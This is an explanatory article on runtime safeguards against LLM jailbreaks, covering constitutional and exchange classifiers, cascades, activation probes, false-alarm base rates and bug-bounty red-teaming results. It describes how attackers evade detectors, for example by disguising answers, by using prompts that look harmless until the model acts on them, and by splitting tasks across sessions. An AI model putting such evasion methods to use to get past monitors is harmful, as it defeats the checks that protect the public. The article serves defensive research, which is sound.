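# Adaptive runtime safeguards and real-time monitoring against new jailbreaks, and their limits

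## What runtime safeguards do and how their errors are counted

A runtime safeguard is a system, separate from an AI model's own training, that inspects or blocks use of the model while people are using it. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Their developers want them to refuse certain requests, above all for help with biological or chemical weapons and with serious cyberattacks. Some users look for ways around those refusals. Runtime safeguards are meant to catch requests the model fails to refuse, and developers can update them as new methods appear.

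A jailbreak is an input strategy that gets a model to give help its developer meant to withhold. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour, according to Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that universal jailbreaks deserve the most attention because a non-expert attempting a complex scientific process needs correct answers at many steps and cannot check them.

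### Why refusal training falls short

A model first learns from a very large body of text, and developers then train it to follow instructions and decline dangerous ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed two reasons why this second stage leaves gaps. The first is competing objectives. The model is trained to be both helpful and safe, and a prompt can set helpfulness against safety. The second is mismatched generalization. The model's general abilities come from far more data than its safety training does, so it may understand a request in a form that the safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the second explanation, using combinations of techniques that the tested model could resist one at a time.

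Refusal training has improved much since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On jailbreaks aimed at severe biological harm, the rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The older model's low figures do not describe ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built the test from prompts designed to beat earlier models and switched off its production safeguards. Even so, 8.5% of a fixed set of hostile cybersecurity prompts got past the refusals of OpenAI's most robust model to that date. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluation by testers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, similarly reports that Anthropic's models resisted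 most attacks but that some still succeeded. Anthropic considers full robustness probably impossible for any AI model.

Adding separate classifiers (smaller AI systems trained to sort harmful text from harmless) can stop many more jailbreak attempts. Sharma and colleagues tested a model on attempts they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. The model alone refused 14% of them. With classifiers checking its inputs and outputs, the figure was over 95%.

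Keeping the detector separate from the main model also makes the defence easier to change. The developer can rewrite the rules that say what to block, generate new training examples from them and retrain the detector without changing the main model. Anthropic did this with the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, its general-access model of June 2026, after the launch version had blocked too many harmless questions. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two will tend to make different mistakes. The share of hostile prompts that get past both depends on how different those mistakes are. If a model let through 8.5% of hostile prompts and a detector missed 5% of them, independent errors would leave about 0.4% getting past both. Real attackers look for prompts that defeat the two together, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

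### One request through the layers

Suppose a user asks for help finding a flaw in server software. The user may run the server and want to repair it, or may want to break in, and the request could be worded the same way in either case. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the major laboratories as converging on "defence in depth", which spreads safeguards over several stages of handling such a request. The details differ by company and product, so the outline below mainly follows the system card for Astra.

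Account checks come first. OpenAI lets vetted security professionals apply for more permissive treatment and applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. Only this stage can distinguish the server's owner from a stranger when the text of a request doesn't show who sent it. However, it doesn't show what the person will ask, and a thief who takes over a trusted account gets the same permissive treatment. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

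An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. This check takes little compute and can stop an openly harmful request immediately, but it has to predict how the model would reply. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports the effect of wrong predictions in its first design, which used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. Of 300 harmful test requests, the classifier cleared 116 as safe and passed them on undefended, and those 116 produced 73% of all successful attacks on the design. The later version protects every request and also checks the response.

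If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse. It can use the whole conversation and often understands the subject better than a small detector does. However, it is also the component that the jailbreak targets, and it normally has no access to the user's other conversations.

More checks run while the model is writing its answer. An output classifier scores the text as it appears and can stop it partway through, but it can miss an answer that looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes tests in which attackers got models to disguise their answers so that only someone who had read the prompt would recognise the harm. An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt, is meant to catch such answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs small detectors on the model's internal activity. When they detect signs that harmful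 content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. None of these checks can determine what the user will do with the answer.

The effect of a block depends on the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that in the Claude apps, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release, and the user is told about the switch. The person asking about the server may therefore still get an answer, but from a weaker model. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get, by default, a refusal that includes a category of reason.

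Later review can detect misuse that no check on a single exchange can. A user can divide a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts, and only someone comparing those records would notice. Providers can then restrict or ban accounts based on the accumulated evidence, which limits further use but does not undo the help already given. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool because defenders and attackers often do the same things.

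Sharma and colleagues compare layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, stacked in the hope that the holes do not line up.

### Thresholds, errors and attackers

A classifier typically produces a score, and the system acts when that score reaches a threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a prompt classifier that anyone can download, lets the operator decide whether to block a high-scoring prompt, send it to a larger model, ask the user for clarification or pass it to a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research laboratory might reasonably use different thresholds for the same scores. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* adds that the scores need calibration, meaning that they should match how often harm occurs. Otherwise, a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within a set limit may not do so in practice.

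At a given threshold, the false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses. For a given detector, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that users would find this frustrating. The margin includes much low-risk security work, including searches for software flaws that other models could already find.

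The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden help. It usually describes the whole system rather than the detector alone, since the model may still refuse when the detector misses an exchange. It also depends on who is attacking and how often they may try. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI accounts for this by giving attackers a limited number of attempts and counting the defence as successful only if it holds against all of them.

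A novel attack is of a kind absent from the detector's training data, while an adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes the attack in response to the defence. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can send a novel attack by luck, and an adaptive attacker may get through by reworking old methods. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests covered novelty to a degree, because half the prompts came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data. OpenAI tested adaptive attacks separately, with an attacker that read the model's replies and adjusted over several turns. Once a detector has been retrained on a novel attack, that attack is no longer novel, but an adaptive attacker can still try again.

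### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, a detector that flags very few harmless exchanges can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The first three figures are invented for illustration. The 0.05% matches the refusal rate on harmless queries that Anthropic reported for its newer classifier system over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

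| Exchanges in one day | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,994,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Of roughly 5,095 alarms, 95 are real, or just under 1.9%. The general formula, which *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applies to detectors of hidden intentions in language models, is:

share of alarms that are real = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

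The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are malicious, here one in 100,000. Raising the catch rate to 100% only increases the share of alarms that are real from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.005% raises that share to about 16%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) had already made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the problem persisted and that the field was still unclear about how low a false alarm rate has to be.

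Measurements on AI systems show the same pattern at much higher base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that flag when an outsider's instructions have taken over an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. (AUROC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above other cases; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) When attacks made up 2% of cases, it still gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were real also depended on the harmless cases. At the same 2%, it was about 12% when all the harmless cases were plainly benign and about 4% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. The false positive rate for a whole service can therefore be much lower than the rate among, say, biologists or security engineers.

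How much a 1.9% hit rate matters depends on what an alarm triggers. It may be tolerable for automatic blocking, since the service in the example wrongly interrupts one harmless exchange in 2,000, and the loss is small if the user gets a reply from another model. The loss is larger when the alarm stops an agent partway through a long task, which OpenAI warned could happen with Astra even in work with no evident connection to cybersecurity. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same general point using fraud prevention, where more false alarms can be justified if they prompt a call back to the customer before a large transfer than if they block routine calls.

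False alarms are a much bigger problem when people have to review them. At five minutes per alarm, again an illustrative figure, 5,095 alarms would take about 425 hours to review, a full day's work for more than fifty people, and only 95 would be malicious exchanges. If accounts were banned after a single alarm, about 98 in 100 bans would be wrong. Reviewers therefore need a filtered queue in which real cases make up a larger share. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach defined risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and only in certain cases to a person. Repeated alarms on one account are stronger evidence than a single alarm, but weaker than if each alarm were independent, because a professional software tester may set off the same detector every day.

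## Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer

To keep false alarms rare, a detector has to learn from harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Ordinary traffic is a poor source of such examples because it contains few attacks and has no labels. Anthropic instead writes rules for what its detectors should block and allow, and uses language models to generate the training examples. Sharma and colleagues call the rules a "constitution" and the resulting detectors Constitutional Classifiers.

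### From written rules to a working detector

The rules are short descriptions in plain English. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals. The permitted list covers topics such as common medications, cleaning products and school chemistry. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money, because this detector is meant only for chemical weapons. Requests for help with those other crimes are left for the model itself to refuse.

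A language model then writes examples for the rules. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which it has trained to assist but not to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write much of the harmful material. The model writes requests, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A filter removes stray refusals, which would otherwise be mislabeled as harmful answers.

In the next step, augmentation, the team translates these examples, paraphrases them, recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines several such changes. Each rewritten example keeps its label, because rewording or translating a request doesn't change whether it is forbidden. Using more kinds of rewriting generally made the detector more robust. Adding attacks that a model had invented from descriptions of known techniques also helped the early prototype. The team left these out of the chemical-weapons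 version because the supposedly harmless examples from the same process were too close to the forbidden categories.

The permitted list helps detectors catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Sharma and colleagues compared detectors trained with and without examples generated from the list, using the same fixed pool of ordinary harmless text for both, and found that including the examples improved robustness by over 40%. The limit on false positives probably explains the improvement. A detector that confuses school chemistry with weapons work needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

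Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material, both of them language models in their own right. The input classifier reads the prompt and gives a verdict. The output classifier has a harder task, because it has to score an answer that the main model is still writing. It produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises this quantity:

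loss = λ × (next-token prediction loss) + sum over all positions t of the error between y and p(t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p(t) is the classifier's estimate of y after the first t tokens. The first term preserves the classifier's ability to predict ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of that term. Early in training, p(t) is the score at position t. It gradually becomes the highest score so far, which matches how the system works in use, where one score above the threshold ends the answer and no later score can undo that.

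The team set the thresholds by trying many pairs of values for the two classifiers and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The limits were 5% for single questions from WildChat and for a set of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse.

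A check that stops an answer midway is only useful if it does so before the user sees harmful information. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For the answers blocked by the output classifier, they used a language model to look for harmful information in the text a user would have seen before the block. The model found some in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

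### What the first generation achieved

Anthropic published its first results, which cover more than one system, in January and February 2025. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. The much lower refusal rate usually quoted for the method comes from a later version.

The prototype was tested in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the top prize of $15,000, they had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten using a single strategy. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points on a checklist of technical details as an unguarded model's answer typically did. About 183 people actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range roughly 3,200 to 7,400),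 which is why the effort is usually described as "over 3,000 hours".

None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. An answer counted if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's. When it needed similar detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining reports. These scores probably overstate the harm, because many of the highest came from very long answers that earned points through their length, or from questions reworded so mildly that the answers were of little use to a weapon maker.

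The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error outside the classifier. The error had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier flagged an answer.

For the later version, the team wrote the chemical-weapons rules, expanded the permitted list and used smaller classifiers. In the automated test described earlier, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement (2025). Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The computation needed to serve the model rose by 23.7%.

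The classifiers again affect specialists more than the average suggests. Among real user conversations about chemistry, they blocked a further 3.4% that the model would have answered. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for people with graduate training. Larger classifiers that were equally robust did better on the hard questions, so the errors seem to be partly due to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

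Anthropic then opened a version about chemical weapons to the public for a week in February 2025. This time, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic accepted one participant's strategy as universal and considered another's borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

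Two features of the demonstration made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated the accounts that kept setting them off and retrained the detectors. Still, the effort was of the same order as in the bounty, and here it was enough. The prototype's clean record may owe something to its willingness to refuse almost half of everything. (The two tests used different questions, so this is hard to settle.)

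How much a partial success helps an attacker depends on how many steps the project has. In an illustrative calculation for a 50-step process, Sharma and colleagues assume that a non-expert completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. With full answers for every step, the chance of completing the process is about 8%. If the attacker gets full answers for only 60% of the steps and half-detailed ones for the rest, the chance falls by around five orders of magnitude. Most of that reduction comes from assuming that one failed step ends the project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

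### When neither half is enough

When one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer, neither can check how the two fit together. The answer "About two hours, on a low heat" could be part of a recipe or part of something much worse, and nobody can tell which without the question. An attacker can therefore use a prompt that seems harmless until the model acts on it, as well as the disguised answers described earlier.

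In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further testing of Anthropic's first design found attacks of both kinds. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt alone, as before. While the main model writes, the exchange classifier also reads each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far, and it can stop the answer at any point. The team did not need a new training method because its existing input classifier already worked well when given the answer too.

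To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, this time by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
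| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities, and it refused fewer ordinary requests. However, its rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two designs were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. A later cascade built from exchange classifiers had almost the same vulnerability rate over 569,000 queries, which makes the improvement more believable.

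It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from reading the prompt and the answer together. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the one that checked answers in the older design, which is why it uses 50% more compute, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers are more robust. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in protected models matters much, because they think the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness.

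Work before this comparison had already checked the whole exchange and found limits to the approach. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from helping with just one task, making a bomb. Their detector read the prompt and the answer together and reasoned through a checklist before deciding. It did better than the other defences they tested, but one jailbreak in a collection of 321 consistently got past it. Because the detector returned a verdict rather than a score, they could not respond by lowering a threshold.

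A classifier that receives both the prompt and the answer may still ignore one of them. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested this in *HaloGuard 2.0* with matched pairs, in which the same prompt appeared once with a safe answer and once with an unsafe one. A detector they had trained conventionally handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the answer, so it would flag a refusal to a harmful question as readily as a harmful reply.

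The training data had made this shortcut pay. Of about 145,000 unsafe answers, 98% were harmful from the first token, so the detector rarely needed to read further to get the right result. The team generated another 106,000 answers, about half of them unsafe, and made roughly half of the unsafe ones turn harmful partway through. They also labelled the exact point where the harm began. Anthropic's first output classifier, by contrast, learned to predict one label for the whole answer from every part of it, including a harmless opening. After the second round of training, the detector's average F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, with 38% fewer false positives. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect.)

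The same weakness could affect any exchange classifier whose training examples mostly pair bad prompts with bad answers. Anthropic's method reduces the risk by generating both harmful and harmless answers to each request, but a matched-pair test would check for the weakness more directly than an overall success rate would.

### What evasion costs the attacker

An attack that gets past a classifier may still make the model's answers worse. The model has to interpret a disguised request and often has to disguise its reply too, which can interfere with answering correctly. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

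Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The more damaging attack left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, while the milder one left about half. Someone using the more damaging attack would get answers not much better than chance on questions of this difficulty.

The gap between the two scores worries the authors because it means that the loss depends on the particular attack and doesn't automatically follow from getting past the classifier. If every evasion did as much damage as the more damaging attack, a classifier would offer considerable protection even against attacks it failed to catch. But attackers can probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. They have every reason to look, and the milder attack shows that there is room for improvement.

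Neither attack in the test used a disguise that makes sense only alongside the prompt, which is the kind an exchange classifier is specifically meant to catch. Such disguises could reduce the model's performance by more or less than these attacks did. A multiple-choice exam also doesn't show how well a model under attack would guide someone through a long procedure, where a single wrong quantity might ruin the result. I expect the loss in performance to be worse there, but these scores can't establish that.

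### Open safeguard models

Anthropic has not released its classifiers, so outsiders cannot check them in this way for weaknesses such as the prompt shortcut. Several other developers publish safeguard models that anyone with suitable hardware can run, and Meta's Llama Guard series is among the best known. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the latest version, Llama Guard 4, judges either a prompt alone or an answer together with its prompt. It comes with 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to election misinformation, and an operator can rewrite them without retraining the model.

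| Model | Parameters | How an operator changes the rules | Who can inspect and tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12 billion | Edit the list of categories | Registered users who accept Meta's licence |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | 20 or 120 billion | Write a policy | Anyone |
| Shieldstral (2026) | 3 billion | Write a yes-or-no question | Anyone |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (2026) | 0.8 billion | Retrain the model | Anyone |
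| Constitutional Classifiers | Not public | Rewrite the constitution and retrain | Anthropic |

Meta asks for a legal name, date of birth and organisation on the download page for *Llama Guard 4 12B*, while OpenAI and Mistral release their models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The newer models make the rules much easier to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads the operator's policy at the time of use and reasons about whether the content breaks it. The operator can read that reasoning, which helps when a policy turns out to be badly worded. However, the reasoning adds delay and takes more computation. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some of its launches, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Shieldstral avoids most of the delay by returning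 a single score without written reasoning. It runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

Most open models check an answer only once it is complete, so an operator must either hold the answer back or risk showing harmful text. HaloGuard 2.0 scores every token as it appears, as Anthropic's classifiers do. Lenin and colleagues report that this scoring takes 0.37 milliseconds per token on a high-end Nvidia processor handling 64 answers at once.

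Small size does not seem to hurt classifiers much on standard tests. *SentGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 88.5 across five benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, an open safeguard from Alibaba. The general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 86.1 and 78.7.

Those benchmarks contain fixed examples, while an attacker can keep trying. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 2, a much older version, and it handled their fixed collection of bomb-making jailbreaks without trouble. But to catch every success they had found with attacks adapted to the defence, it would have had to refuse 6% to 38% of ordinary requests, depending on the attack. Publishing a safeguard lets a hospital or a small company examine it and retrain it for local needs, but it also lets attackers run automated searches for its mistakes on their own computers, where no provider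 can see failed attempts.

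## Screening cheaply and escalating suspicious cases

Anthropic's exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. Nearly all of that compute goes to harmless conversations, most of which a much weaker detector could clear. A cascade therefore uses a detector that needs little compute to screen every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate detector that needs more compute and decides whether to block them.

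The first detector, which uses little compute, can flag far more traffic than a detector that blocks answers itself, because a false alarm leads only to a second check. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Opus 4 sent about 10% of traffic to a second detector that uses more compute, whereas refusing that much traffic would make a chatbot close to unusable.

### What a cascade costs and what it can miss

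The running cost has two parts:

cost of cascade = cost of cheap detector + share escalated × cost of costly detector

The first detector in Anthropic's cascade used about a third as much compute as the second. If running the second detector on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first detector accounts for 77% of that because it reads every exchange, while the second reads only the escalated ones.

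The whole system cost 5.4 times less to run than the earlier exchange classifier, mostly because Anthropic had also moved the expensive detector to a newer model and made the surrounding software more efficient. The updated detector alone cut the cost threefold. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the simple formula gives.

A cascade of this kind refuses an exchange only if both detectors flag it. That reduces false refusals, but the second detector never runs on an attack that the first one clears. If the first detector flagged 98% of attacks and the second caught 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first detector's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data. This offers less assurance against novel attacks, because the first detector is a small model and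 may misclassify attacks unlike those in the data.

Making the costly detector even more efficient would save little, because the cascade's cost would only fall from 0.43 to 0.33 even if the detector were free. A large saving requires a much cheaper way to screen everything.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, revises that list through a series of steps called layers, and uses the result to choose the next token. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how hard they are for people to interpret, but a small detector called an activation probe can learn which patterns of activations tend to accompany harmful content.

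Anthropic uses a linear probe, the simplest kind. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = σ(z(t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, joined end to end across the layers, W is the list of weights, and b is a learned constant. The total z(t) is a logit, where 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, 3 to about 95%, and −3 to about 5%.

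The probe adds little computation because the protected model computes the activations anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

However, only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe. A company that uses a model through another firm's service can add a text classifier but not its own probe. A probe also doesn't carry over from one model to another, because the activation patterns differ. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation-based detectors separately for each model.

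### Why one spike should not end an answer

A probe scores every token, so a long answer gives it thousands of chances to make a mistake. The invented logits below show the problem. Answer A is harmless but contains one word that resembles something dangerous. Answer B is harmful from the third token on.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: logit | −3 | −2 | −3 | 5 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
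| A: average of last four | | | | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −2.5 |
| B: logit | −3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B: average of last four | | | | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

No threshold on the individual logits can stop B without also stopping A, because A's single spike of 5 is higher than anything in B. A threshold of 1.5 on the averages stops B and lets A continue. Averaging delays the stop by two tokens, since B's individual logits pass 1.5 at the fourth token and its average passes 1.5 at the sixth.

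Cunningham and colleagues average over the last M tokens during training:

z̄(t) = (1/M) × [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)]

They found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through. In live use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running total, so the system only has to store one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

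The training labels cause a second problem, which smoothing doesn't solve. As with Anthropic's first output classifier, one label covers the whole text, including any harmless opening. Suppose two answers share the same harmless opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout that opening.

The team's solution is to weight the tokens in the loss:

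loss = sum over t of w(t) × error between y and σ(z̄(t))

w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄(s)/τ) over all positions s)

As before, y is the label, with 1 for harmful. The error is binary cross-entropy, the standard measure for yes-or-no predictions. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. The team set it to 1.

For the five averages of answer B in the table, the weights are about 2%, 8%, 21%, 35% and 35%. The probe can therefore score the opening low with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the later part high. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts the most weight on the tokens that look most dangerous, so training mainly corrects the scores most likely to cause a false alarm.

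A probe trained without smoothing or weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one reduced the number, and adding both reduced it most. The weighted loss also did better than the one Anthropic had used for its first output classifier. The probe that read every layer had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on stored jailbreak attempts, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

### Why a probe and a classifier make different mistakes

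The stored attempts came from about 7,000 exchanges by human red-teamers whose work the team had kept out of all classifier training. With every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the linear probe beat the small model that had been the cascade's low-compute detector. It almost matched the high-compute detector, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The measured block rates may be too high, because the test counted an attack as blocked even if the detector flagged it only near the end of the answer.

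The probe's main weakness was a higher rate of false alarms on harmless scientific questions, which makes it a poor choice for blocking answers by itself. It works better combined with a text classifier. Both learn from the same exchanges, but they use different information. A text classifier has to interpret a disguised request itself. The protected model must also interpret the request to answer it usefully, so its activations may show the meaning even when the wording hides it. But a linear probe can only add up weighted activations, while a text classifier is a full language model that can use the context in more complex ways.

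This explanation is plausible and consistent with the scores, but not proved. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku classifier's. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, although the second text classifier takes far more compute to run than a probe. They chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to report the results, which somewhat inflates the combinations' performance. Equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the effect is probably small for that pair.

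Anthropic's production system uses the probe twice. The probe screens every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The system then combines their logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the blocking threshold is 1, and a history student's question about chemical warfare gets a logit of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the student gets an answer. If a disguised attack gets 4 from the probe and −0.5 from the classifier, the final score is about 2.0 and the system blocks it. A cascade that based its final decision only on the classifier's score would have let that attack through.

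### The production system

Anthropic first ran this system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges.

Most of the saving follows from the formula for a cascade's compute use. The probe uses almost no compute, so the system uses about 0.055 times as much as running the Haiku classifier on everything. The two-stage version used 0.43 on the same scale, nearly eight times as much, and that ratio matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

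They then paid outsiders to attack the system, as they had with the earlier versions. Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody got adequate answers to all eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on ordinary traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval for the rate |
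|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the production system's advantage in robustness is much less certain. The system refuses slightly more ordinary traffic than the two versions before it, but less than the oldest design.

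### How little one or two discoveries settle

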